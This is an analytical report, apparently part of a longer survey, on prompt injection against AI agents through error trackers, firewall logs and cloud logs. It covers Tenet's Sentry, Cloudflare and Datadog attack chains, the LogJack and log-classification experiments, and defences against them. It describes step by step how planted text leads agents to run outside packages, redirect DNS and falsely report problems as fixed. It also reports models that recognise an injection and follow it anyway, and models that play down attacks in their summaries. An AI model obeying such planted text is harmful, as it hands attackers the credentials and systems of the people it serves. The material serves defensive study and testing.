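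Grafana Labs and Noma agree that Grafana patched the image flaw quickly, and neither company knows of a real attack that used it. *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration* (eSecurity Planet) reports that Noma's researchers had not observed one. McManus maintains that there was "no reasonable way" to trigger an exploit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Grafana's team worked with Noma to validate the findings. The team may have confirmed the image flaw without accepting that the whole attack worked as Noma described.

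Testers of similar attacks can avoid this argument by recording every user message and assistant warning. A flaw that leaks data after one routine question deserves a much higher score than one that requires the user to overrule the assistant several times.

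## Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog: error reports and blocked requests read by AI agents

In Tenable's test of Gemini Cloud Assist, text planted in a log produced a misleading link, which an engineer still had to click. Many agents that read logs and error reports can also run commands or change settings, so an agent that follows planted text can cause damage directly.

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated this twice in 2026. In June it described "agentjacking", in which a fake error report led coding agents to run an outsider's program. In August, at DEF CON, it presented "ghostjacking", which extended the attack to more products, including a firewall that records the requests it blocks. Nearly all the evidence comes from Tenet, and press accounts disagree about what several of its numbers mean.

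### A fake error with a repair attached

Sentry collects error reports from software. When a page on a shop's website crashes in a customer's browser, code on the page sends Sentry the error message and some technical details, using a key called a Data Source Name (DSN) that identifies the shop's Sentry project. The page's code has to include the DSN, so any visitor can find it. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) notes that Sentry documents this as safe, because the DSN lets its holder submit reports but not read them.

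This was a reasonable design when only people read the reports, since a false one would merely waste a developer's time. The risk grew when companies used MCP to connect Sentry to coding agents, which can run commands on a developer's computer. The Hacker News (2026) describes Tenet's attack in these steps:

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the target's public website.
2. The attacker uses it to send Sentry a made-up error, with no password.
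3. The error's message field and the names of its context entries (labels for extra technical details) contain text formatted like a "Resolution" from Sentry.
4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
5. The agent fetches the error through Sentry's MCP server, which presents the fake resolution in the same layout as Sentry's own guidance.
6. The agent runs the recommended command with the developer's full privileges.

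The command downloaded a software package from a public registry and ran it immediately. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) explains that Tenet used its own package, made for validation. A malicious package could have taken whatever the developer's account could access, which often includes cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

Developers run diagnostic commands when they investigate errors, so an agent doing the same job has little reason to suspect a planted one. Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, told TechSpective (2026) that successful attacks look like a diagnostic step, not an order to forget earlier instructions.

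An earlier attack on Datadog's public code repository was cruder. In February 2026, someone opened two issues to manipulate a Claude-based tool that sorted new issues, according to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026). The text contained instructions to label every issue, change who owned parts of the code and post a story to Slack. Claude called the issue malicious and carried on sorting. The requests were unrelated to the tool's job, which probably made them easier to recognise, though the two cases also involved different set-ups.

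Tenet tried telling agents in their system prompts to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the package. Sternberg's interpretation is that an agent sees the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it does not apply a warning about outside data. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that the style of a passage can outweigh its label.

Tenet also describes the attack as invisible to every security control, because every step is authorised. The developer authorised the agent, someone authorised the connection to Sentry, and the agent is allowed to run commands. This explains why a permission check would not stop the attack, but the claim is too broad, because a company can block a computer from downloading unfamiliar packages or contacting unknown servers. Tenet's own free hardening tool does much the same.

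### What the 85% success rate measures

Tenet's most quoted result is a success rate of 85%. The Hacker News reports that this rate comes from tests against more than 100 organisations, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that Tenet tested more than 100 "real-world targets".

Tenet Security uses the number differently, writing that more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. Hackread also reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test package. The number cannot be both the targets and the successes in the same experiment, because an 85% success rate against 100 targets would mean 85 successes, while 100 successes would require about 118 attempts.

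There is also a practical reason to doubt that the 85% success rate comes from live organisations. Tenet's package sent a message back only when an agent ran it. If an agent read the error and ignored it, or nobody asked an agent about Sentry that week, Tenet would have received nothing. It could therefore count successes in live organisations but not failures, and it needed both to calculate a success rate. The 85% probably comes from sessions that Tenet, or someone working with it, could watch.

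A detail in *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), by the consultancy Propelex, suggests the same thing. The paper attributes the failed 15% to agents that happened to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command, which someone would have to see the agent's session to know.

Whichever version is right, the rate seems to describe what happens after an agent has read the planted error. It doesn't include the chance that a developer asks about Sentry and the agent picks this error from what may be hundreds. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that nobody had independently reproduced the figure yet.

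Tenet's rate is not comparable with the roughly 3% in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which counted every attempt, including the poor ones. Tenet measured an attack it had already refined, on agents that could run commands.

### Whether the organisations had agreed

Running a program on another company's computer without permission may be illegal even if the program is harmless, so it matters whether Tenet's targets had consented. Propelex calls them "consenting organizations" but gives no evidence. Other accounts suggest they had not consented. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the tests as "successfully compromising" several Fortune 500 companies, and Tenet Security's webinar page, *Agentjacking*, advertises "real findings from the wild".

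Tenet usually uses the phrase "controlled testing", which could mean that the targets had agreed, or only that the package was harmless and limited in what it sent back. Propelex mentions that the package's messages carried responsible-disclosure headers, which tell anyone who notices the traffic that it comes from a security researcher. Targets who had agreed to the test would have less need of such a notice.

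The range of organisations also looks more like the result of sending errors to whoever had a public key than like a panel of volunteers, although Tenet could have recruited such a mixture. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-review software, lists a large enterprise, a hosting provider, a scientific computing firm, several young startups and a cloud-security vendor. One of the agents was a copy of OpenAI's Codex inside an automated build pipeline. Neither Propelex nor Hyrax describes how Tenet asked for permission, so it remains unclear whether the organisations volunteered.

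Whether the organisations had agreed to the test also affects the value of the evidence. Testing them without their agreement would be more troubling, but their agents would have been working as they do on any other day, so the hundred or so successes would be strong evidence that the attack works in practice. If they had agreed, some may have set up an agent and asked it the right question for the purpose of the test.

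A security team can avoid the problem by testing only its own Sentry project. It can submit an error containing a canary through its own DSN, then have a developer who knows about the test ask the agent to investigate.

### A blocked request that changed DNS records

Ghostjacking comprises three attack chains, which appear below beside the June attack.

| Chain | Attacker-writable field | Trigger | Authority | Result |
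|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry (June) | Message and context names of an error event | A developer asks an agent to fix unresolved issues | Run commands as the developer | The agent ran an outsider's package |
| Cloudflare | User-Agent header of a blocked request | An analyst asks an agent to review blocked requests | Read firewall logs and change DNS records | The agent redirected a domain |
| Datadog | A log entry submitted with a public token | An engineer asks an agent to check for errors | Run commands and read credentials | The agent ran code that sent out secrets |
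| Sentry with Seer | An error event | A coding agent looks up the error through Sentry | Run commands as the developer | The agent ran a package that Sentry's own AI had recommended |

Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors. Its web application firewall blocks requests that look like attacks and logs them, including the User-Agent header, which Tenable also used against Gemini. In Tenet's demonstration, the attacker sends a request meant to be blocked. The firewall correctly blocks it and writes the attacker's text into a log that the company's staff and agents read.

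SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the next steps in the most detail. Tenet disguised the text as output from a security scanner that had found a fault in the site's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers which machines to contact for a given domain. The agent, Cursor, could read Cloudflare's data through one MCP connection and change settings through another. To fix the supposed fault, it changed the site's address and added an alias, which allowed web and email traffic to go to the attacker's domain. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

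The attack is hard to notice because the analyst asked for a review of blocked requests and received a report of a problem found and fixed. Unless they check the DNS records themselves, they may have no reason to look further until customers or colleagues report trouble.

Tenet says the attack also worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which SC Media reports was running Sonnet 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) adds that Tenet used the set-up Cloudflare recommends. If this means nine successes in exactly ten runs, the sample is small, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even 55% would be alarming for an agent that can redirect a company's domain, but the nine-in-ten figure is too imprecise to compare models, and it does not apply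 to other models or wording.

### Datadog's public tokens

Datadog collects logs and performance data from a company's systems. Like Sentry, it issues a key, called a client token, that lets a web page send reports from a visitor's browser. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these tokens in the code of web pages and in the headers websites send to browsers.

An attacker with a token can write an entire log entry, whereas the Cloudflare attacker controls only parts of one. Tenet used a token to plant an "urgent diagnostic" alert with a recommended fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the command in that fix, which downloaded a package and sent out cloud credentials and other secrets. SC Media reports that this attack also targeted Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, but gives no success rate.

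### One AI vouching for planted text to another

In the fourth chain, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, sits between the attacker and the coding agent. Seer analyses errors and suggests causes and fixes. According to SC Media, when Cursor contacts Sentry's MCP server about the planted error, Seer reads the error first and presents the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor receives the fix as a recommendation from the company's monitoring product and runs the package.

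Tenet calls this lateral movement between agents, borrowing the term for an intruder's movement from one computer in a network to the next. Seer did not need permission to run commands, because it could repeat the advice to an agent that had it. A company that reviewed Seer alone might reasonably have given it a low risk score, because it only writes analyses.

The extra step can also hide where the advice came from. In the June attack, a careful agent or developer could see that the instruction was part of an error report, but that clue may be gone once Seer has restated it. A filter between the two agents that searches for the attacker's exact words could also miss a paraphrase. Because paraphrasing can remove a unique word, a test of such a chain should not rely on one surviving. The tester can plant a harmless but unusual recommendation, check whether it appears in the first agent's analysis,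 then check separately whether the second agent acts on it.

Tenet also used one AI system to devise an attack on another. SecurityWeek reports that Tenet ran the attacker and target in separate sessions with memory switched off. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, until it carried out the attack. This was a laboratory exercise, but an attacker could do the same with a copy of the target's agent. A detailed refusal in a test log may therefore help an attacker more than a short one.

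PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) says that all the reported ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests. The doubts about consent therefore concern the June work.

### Counting the exposed companies

Infosecurity Magazine opens its report on ghostjacking by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The only figures in the article that could support this are for product use, which show that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a Cloudflare customer is vulnerable to this attack only if it has connected an agent to its firewall logs, an agent that reads them can change DNS records, and someone at the company asks for a review.

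SC Media reports that Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a "potentially susceptible" Cloudflare MCP set-up, including six in the Fortune 500. Those six are 1.2% of the Fortune 500, about one-fortieth of the headline claim. The count of 48 is a minimum, because outsiders usually cannot see which agents a company has connected to its tools, and it covers set-ups that might be susceptible, not successful attacks.

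Two articles on the news site Forkast give figures in between. Hayes (2026), in *The Architecture of Failure*, says more than 15,000 organisations were exposed through Cloudflare, including 27% of the Fortune 1000. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*, repeats the percentage. Neither explains how Tenet arrived at the percentage. The site labels both writers a "Forkast mind", which may mean that an AI system wrote the articles, so they are weak support for such large numbers.

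| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the Fortune 500 | Apparently, customers of Cloudflare or Datadog | Whether an agent reads the logs and can act |
| More than 15,000 organisations | "Exposed" through Cloudflare, on an unstated basis | How anyone established the exposure |
| At least 48 organisations | Cloudflare MCP set-ups that may be susceptible | Set-ups that Tenet could not see, and whether the attack would work on these |
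| 2,388 organisations | Owners of Sentry DSNs that Tenet found and judged usable | Whether an agent reads their errors |
| More than 2,700 tokens | Public Datadog tokens | How many organisations own them, and whether an agent reads the logs |
| More than 100 agents | Agents that ran Tenet's package | How many organisations received a planted error |

According to Hyrax, Tenet found the 2,388 organisations through passive searches of public code and internet scans. A public DSN lets an outsider write to the error tracker, which is the first step of the attack. Any company that uses Sentry on its website has a public DSN, and SecurityWeek puts Sentry's users at close to four million developers, so 2,388 is almost certainly far too low a count of writable error trackers. It may also be far too high a count of vulnerable companies, because many of the organisations may have no agent that reads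 their errors.

The hundred or so agents that ran the package are better evidence than any of the larger numbers, because in those cases the whole chain worked, from the public key to a command on a company's machine. Later coverage still exaggerated some details. Hackread describes one of the organisations as a technology company worth about $250 billion, while Hyrax gives that figure as the approximate valuation of the organisation's parent.

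A company can work out its own exposure without these totals by finding its public keys in its website's code and listing the agents connected to its monitoring tools. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends assuming that outsiders already have the keys. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at IANS, adds intrusion alerts, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets to the systems that outsiders can write to. Tenet predicts that the same pattern applies to Splunk connected to a build system and to Datadog connected to Kubernetes, which manages servers, but it did not demonstrate those attacks.

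### How the vendors responded

Tenet reported the June attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026, and Sentry's leadership replied the same day, according to Hyrax. Sentry acknowledged the issue but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific string, which Hackread identifies as the validation text from Tenet's proof of concept. The filter would therefore stop a copy of Tenet's test but not an attacker who used different words. If a security team repeats the published test and it fails, the team would need to try its own wording before drawing any conclusion.

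Tenet also reported the ghostjacking findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. According to Tenet, as reported by SC Media, the companies fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge that they cannot eliminate the underlying pattern at their end. It is unclear from this account what Cloudflare or Datadog changed, if anything, so a customer would have to ask them or test.

In the same talk, Tenet presented a different flaw, which Anthropic had already patched. A poisoned document could give Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, an access token from the attacker's own account. The gateway that was supposed to restrict network traffic accepted the token, so data could leave. Tenet says Anthropic patched the flaw without issuing a CVE identifier. The gateway was ordinary software, so Anthropic could correct its token check, but a model's tendency to follow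 a convincing repair note is much harder to correct.

### Who should fix a flaw between three products

Sentry argues that its service has to accept arbitrary text. Real error messages contain code, commands and whatever a customer typed before the crash, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker would also discard reports that developers need. A secret key would not help either, because the browser's owner could read any key the browser uses. Daniel Vaughan's *Agentjacking* (2026), a post on defences for Codex users, calls Sentry's position "architecturally honest" and reports that Sentry left model vendors and agent developers to address the root cause.

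This argument is persuasive about the point where reports enter Sentry, but less so about what Sentry does with them afterwards. Sentry's MCP server made the fake resolution look like Sentry's guidance, and Seer turned it into a recommendation. Sentry could strip formatting that imitates its own headings, mark any text that arrived through a public key, and stop Seer from repeating commands found in error messages. A model might still follow the planted text, for the reasons David C gives, but the text would no longer look like advice from Sentry.

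The agent makers control whether a command runs without approval. If Propelex is right about the 15% of attempts that failed, a request for confirmation stopped the attack in those cases. Sternberg argues that telling a legitimate package from a malicious one takes knowledge of the business that no AI laboratory has. An agent could still pause before it installs a package the project has never used, without judging whether it is malicious. This defence can fail because the developer has just asked for a fix and may approve a command that looks like one.

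Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to settle who was responsible for what. He told TechSpective that Sentry cannot see what happens in a customer's agent session, and that Anthropic cannot see enough of the customer's business. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* sums up the result as "Nobody wants to own the fix". Tenet proposes watching the agent as it works and stopping it before it acts, and sells that kind of product. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch on 17 June, days after the first disclosure.

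For now, the deploying organisation is best placed to act, because only it can see which public sources an agent reads and what the agent may do afterwards. Tenet's free tool, agent-jackstop, shows some of the options. It blocks outbound network access by default, requires a person to approve every command, keeps the agent's commands from reading credentials, and instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted. Tenet's own tests give little reason to rely on that instruction, but the other three measures do not depend on the model's judgement. The tool covers only Cursor and Claude Code.

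Hyrax proposes a later check, in which a reviewer searches the code an agent has written for unfamiliar network addresses or new access to credentials. This could catch a backdoor that planted text had led the agent to write. It would come too late for the attack Tenet demonstrated, in which the package runs while the agent is still investigating and can steal credentials before there is any code to review.

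Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the package download in both Sentry chains and the Datadog chain. It would probably not have stopped the Cloudflare chain, because the agent changed the DNS through a Cloudflare connection the company had approved. A rule that requires approval for typed commands might also miss the change if the product does not treat an MCP request as a command. A more dependable defence against the Cloudflare chain is to give the agent that reviews blocked requests read-only access, and leave DNS changes to a person or to a separate agent that never sees the log.

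## Two experiments on instructions hidden in logs

Tenet's field results don't give a security team a usable success rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many planted errors failed. Two experiments from spring 2026 counted both successes and failures. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether agents would run commands planted in cloud logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether planted text would make a model misjudge the attack recorded in the same log.

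### Commands planted in cloud logs

Harsh Shah, who works at Amazon but did this research independently, stored 42 texts as real resources in Amazon's cloud. They took the form of application logs, error reports, build output, records of account activity, and logs from Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Thirty-two contained an attack, and ten were harmless controls. Most attacks aimed to gain permissions, copy data out, change settings or create new resources. Six tried to run the attacker's own code.

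Shah disguised the attacks to different degrees. The obvious ones contained text saying that they overrode the system. Some were written like repair notes and cited invented company procedures. Others split a command across several lines or hid it in structured data.

Each model worked as a debugging agent, with three tools for reading logs and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted every command before it could run and ended the session at the first one that matched a list of dangerous patterns, such as a change to account permissions. Each of the eight models received every text five times, for 160 attack runs and 50 control runs per model.

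Shah reports two rates. The hijack rate is the share of attack runs in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. The influence rate counts runs with any dangerous command. These are the results when the prompt told the agent it could investigate and fix problems:

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous command on harmless logs | Model flagged the injection |
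|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Disguising the attack made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five runs and followed a disguised one in all five. Devstral ran a planted permissions command in all five runs and justified it by writing that the logs documented the resolution. Tenet's fake repair for Sentry relied on the same kind of disguise.

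Shah then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to report its findings and not execute any fixes. The hijack rate fell to 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.6% for Opus and Qwen, and zero for four other models. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of runs. No model issued a dangerous command on the harmless logs.

This instruction worked much better than Tenet's warning that tool output was untrusted, although the two tests used different agents. One likely reason is that the instruction ruled out every fix, genuine or planted, so the model didn't have to judge where any text came from. But the instruction also stops the agent from making repairs its owner may want, and Llama's result shows that some models will ignore it. If an agent only has to report, taking away its command tools is safer than asking it not to use them.

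A third prompt told the agent to execute any fix directly. For the six attacks that tried to run outside code, this raised the number of runs in which GPT-4o carried out the attack from 22 to 28 out of 30, but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model carried out any of these attacks under any prompt.

### Why 160 runs are not 160 independent trials

Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in 160 attempts, but its true rate could still be above zero. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. He uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which suits results that are either a success or a failure. With no successes, the upper limit is the rate p at which 160 failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

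(1 − p)^160 = 0.025

This gives p = 2.3%, so the interval for Sonnet runs from 0% to 2.3%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. But Shah used each attack text five times, and the five results tend to agree, as they did for GPT-4o. If all five always agreed, there would effectively be only 32 observations. Sonnet's upper limit would then be about 11%. GPT-4o's interval, which Shah gives as 44.5% to 60.4%, would widen to roughly 35% to 70%.

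The true amount of information lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate it by dividing 160 by 1 + 4r, where r is the correlation between two runs of the same text. If r is 0.5, the 160 runs give about as much information as 53 independent ones. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) accounts for the same problem in tests on a small open model. It estimates that an attacker who sends the same prompt ten times has a 93.6% chance of at least one success, which is lower than its estimate for ten independent attempts.

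The gap between Llama and Sonnet is far too wide to be chance, but the 3.7-point gap between Devstral and Kimi could easily be. Another limit is that Shah wrote all 32 attacks himself. More runs would give a more precise rate for his attacks but wouldn't show how a model would respond to someone else's.

### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 25 of 160 attack runs (15.6%) and in 9 of 50 control runs on harmless logs (18%). The influence rate for Opus therefore shows no effect of the attacks. Without the controls, a reader would probably have taken the 15.6% as the attacks' success rate.

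Some of the controls were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands engineers had used. An agent that runs those commands again could damage a working system with no attacker involved. Shah concludes that models differ in whether they treat operational text as instructions or as information. Opus executed the attacker's exact command in 14 runs, so planted text is a real danger. But a company that fixed only the injection problem might still have an agent that makes unwanted changes.

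Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the opposite pattern. It issued dangerous commands in 88.1% of attack runs but only 2% of harmless ones, so the attack texts seem to cause almost all of that behaviour. Its hijack rate of 53.8% probably understates the damage, because an altered copy of the planted command does not count as a hijack. In one case, Gemini flagged a text as suspicious, removed the attacker's web address from the command, and ran the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

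Sonnet's result is harder to interpret. It never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 attack runs and in none of the harmless runs. Shah thinks the planted text influenced commands the model came up with itself. The runs are clustered, so as few as seven texts could account for all 31. If only seven of the 42 texts could provoke such commands, ten controls picked at random would miss all seven about one time in eight. Chance could therefore explain the result, though it may not be the most likely explanation.

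The controls also describe different incidents from the attacks, so a more alarming incident could prompt a more drastic repair even without an injection. A better control would be the same log with the planted text removed.

### Noticing an injection and resisting it

Opus flagged the injection in 80% of runs and Sonnet in 72%, but Opus sometimes ran the planted command and Sonnet never did, so the model that flags injections more often is not necessarily less likely to follow them.

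Shah goes further and argues that high detection rates do not prevent execution, but his totals for the Claude models can't establish this. Opus failed to flag the injection in 32 runs and issued dangerous commands in 25, so all 25 could have come from runs in which it didn't flag it. The Gemini case is better evidence because the model detected the injection and still followed it in the same run.

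Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) describe an even clearer case in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. They built a disk image made to look like it came from a suspect's computer, and planted a note in it asking any AI agent to contact a web address before reporting its findings. The model, gemma-4-12b, considered in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but contacted the address anyway. In a real case, this could have warned the suspect. This was a single run on a small model, but it shows that a model can recognise an attack without refusing it.

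A test record should therefore list the model's warnings and its actions separately. A warning has some value if a person reads it in time, but an agent can run a command seconds after writing the warning.

### Attack reports that play down the attack

An assistant that cannot run commands may still mislead the person who relies on it. Pandey of DigitalOcean and Bhujang of Arizona State University tested this with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated logs modelled on two public datasets, with entries showing malicious activity such as database attacks and password guessing. They then added an instruction to one field that an attacker could control, such as the User-Agent header or the username in a failed login.

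They compared four kinds of planted text. The first was a direct override, telling the model to ignore its instructions. The second was a false claim that a security administrator had approved the entry. The third imitated structure so that it appeared to end the log and add a final verdict, much as Tenable's punctuation had appeared to close the User-Agent field. The fourth put the name of an encoding scheme before a plain instruction, to confuse filters that look for keywords.

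The model had to classify each log as benign or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang ran each task with no defence and with three simple ones. The first put labels around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The second combined the labels with a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the third combined the labels with a fixed set of permitted answers. The combinations of attack, task and defence made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 benign logs.

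Direct overrides never made the model label a malicious log as benign, under any defence, and they reached at most 15% in the other tasks. The fake encoding failed everywhere. False authority and imitated structure did much better:

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the log | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
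| Label the log | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend a response | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang did not report testing the same logs without planted text, but the fake encoding provides a rough control. The model ignored it and correctly handled every malicious log that contained it. An inability to recognise the attacks is therefore very unlikely to explain the 96%, although the odd-looking text might have made those logs seem more suspicious.

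Averaged over all tasks and attacks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Two attacks that hardly ever worked carry half the weight in that average. For the other two, false authority and imitated structure, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. An attacker who has read the results would use only these two, so the higher figures are a better guide to the remaining risk.

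The average also doesn't show that one attack succeeded more often against a stronger defence. False authority succeeded in 15% of labelling attempts when the defence used labels alone, but in 33% when it used fixed answers as well. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model has already read the false claim by the time the restriction applies, and that with few answers to choose from, the claim leads it to answer "benign" more often.

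The reported margin of error for the main results is about 7 to 9 percentage points. It accounts for variation between logs, but not between different wordings of the same trick.

They also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but none succeeded against the real model. A red team that tests only with well-known override phrases, or against a stand-in for its real model, could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

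### Why summaries fared worst

A model that labels a log makes one choice, and an obvious database attack is hard to mislabel. A summary requires many small choices about what to include and how serious to make it sound, and planted text can affect any of them. In the undefended test with imitated structure, the model never used a formal "benign" label in its summaries. Instead, it left out the attack, played it down, or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring tool that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

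Some of the gap also comes from the scoring, which defined failure more broadly for summaries than for labels. Pandey and Bhujang counted a label as a failure only if it was "benign", but they counted a summary as a failure if it had an omission or a benign conclusion. The broader definition alone seems unlikely to produce 96%, though, and an omission does harm if the analyst never opens the original log.

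Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields it relied on for any benign verdict. This would also help with summaries, because an analyst could see that the "administrator's approval" came from the User-Agent header of the request under investigation.

### Filters that missed text in log format

LogJack separately tested commercial filters, which scan text for prompt injection before a model acts on it. Shah set them to record detections without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, the one with an explicit override phrase. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not scan the logs because it does not inspect tool results.

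The filters that could read the text detected the same attacks once Shah removed the log formatting. He calls the formatting's effect contextual camouflage. The filters learned from examples that look like attacks. In a log, the planted command is not hidden or encoded, but it sits among timestamps, service names and error messages, where a repair note seems normal. A test that pastes the bare attack into a filter will therefore overstate the protection, so the tester should send the attack through the real log system instead.

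Google told Shah that ways around its safety filters fall outside its reward programme, however serious or easy they are. He also reported the problem to Microsoft.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for another filter. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to check each message before the main model reads it and to check the answer afterwards. A model without the filter recognised 25% of 200 hostile texts. Adding the filter raised this to 94.5%, and it wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines.

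This is compatible with Shah's results because the two tests used different kinds of text. Koutidis and colleagues took harmful requests from three public collections of jailbreak prompts and placed them inside log entries. Such requests look out of place in a log, whereas Shah's disguised attacks looked like the advice an engineer would hope to find. NeMo Guardrails might do well on LogJack too, but we can't tell from this test. The checks also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is tolerable for an investigation but too slow for checking logins.

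A filter can also use the fixed structure of a log. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which planted log data led agents to compromise the systems they managed. A sanitiser built around that data's structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. This approach seems more promising than judging whether a sentence sounds malicious, because the log's format shows which fields an outsider can write. The approach is harder to apply to error messages, for the reasons Sentry gave.

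### Results on newer models

Several of the tested models were old when the two studies appeared, and none is among the strongest now. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, provides some evidence on later models. He built a simulated company network with 35 kinds of log and had Google's models review security alerts. He measured the danger that a model closes an alert about a real attack, so that no analyst looks at it.

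Canale compared the same cases with and without planted instructions, a control that LogJack lacked. Fixed phrases, such as a request to classify the event as harmless, made the small, cheap model Gemini 3.1 flash-lite close only one extra case and had no effect on Gemini 4.

He then had another model act as the attacker. It wrote text for fields an attacker could control, received only the verdict, and tried again. The successful texts gave cover stories, such as presenting a command as part of an authorised emergency repair, and contained no instructions.

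| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Remaining cases closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |

Gemini 4 did better, and the attacker gained nothing from further attempts. But the 17% is only four of the remaining 24 cases, and a 95% interval would run from about 5% to 37%. The numbers also come from a simulation and an attacker with a small budget, so they give only a rough idea of how a real attack would go.

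Cover stories make prompt injection harder to define. A false statement that an engineer approved a program would deceive a person too. Telling the model to treat every field as data does not help much, because the false statement is itself data. The model would have to check the claim against a record that the attacker cannot change, such as the company's list of approved repairs.

Other evidence suggests that cover stories often fail. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. In their own tests, planted notes worked less often on larger models. However, even the larger models were small enough to run on a local computer, and in many failed attempts the agent never opened the note.

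### Limiting what the model can do

If models and filters both let some planted text through, a company can still limit what the agent does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, finds that such limits give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible. Two designs from autumn 2026 apply this idea to security teams.

Koutidis and colleagues have the model choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user, and supply a detail such as the address. Ordinary software checks the detail's format and inserts it into a prewritten command. This would stop the kind of attack in LogJack that made agents download and run outside code, because the model cannot write its own commands.

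The live test gives less support than the paper's summary suggests. The system received 54 simulated alerts and proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block an attacker's address. One chose the wrong target for stopping a program, and four proposed blocking an address when the test called for disabling a stolen account. Koutidis and colleagues write that their format check would have rejected the wrong target. But they required manual approval for every action and approved none, so the check never had to stop one. They mention only one alert with injected text, which the model handled correctly, so the test provides more evidence about ordinary mistakes than about attacks.

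An attacker can also misuse a permitted action. For example, planted text could lead the model to block the address of the company's payment provider. The address has a valid format, so the command would run as designed. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still influence the choice of action and target. A company could reduce the risk with a list of addresses that no automated action may block.

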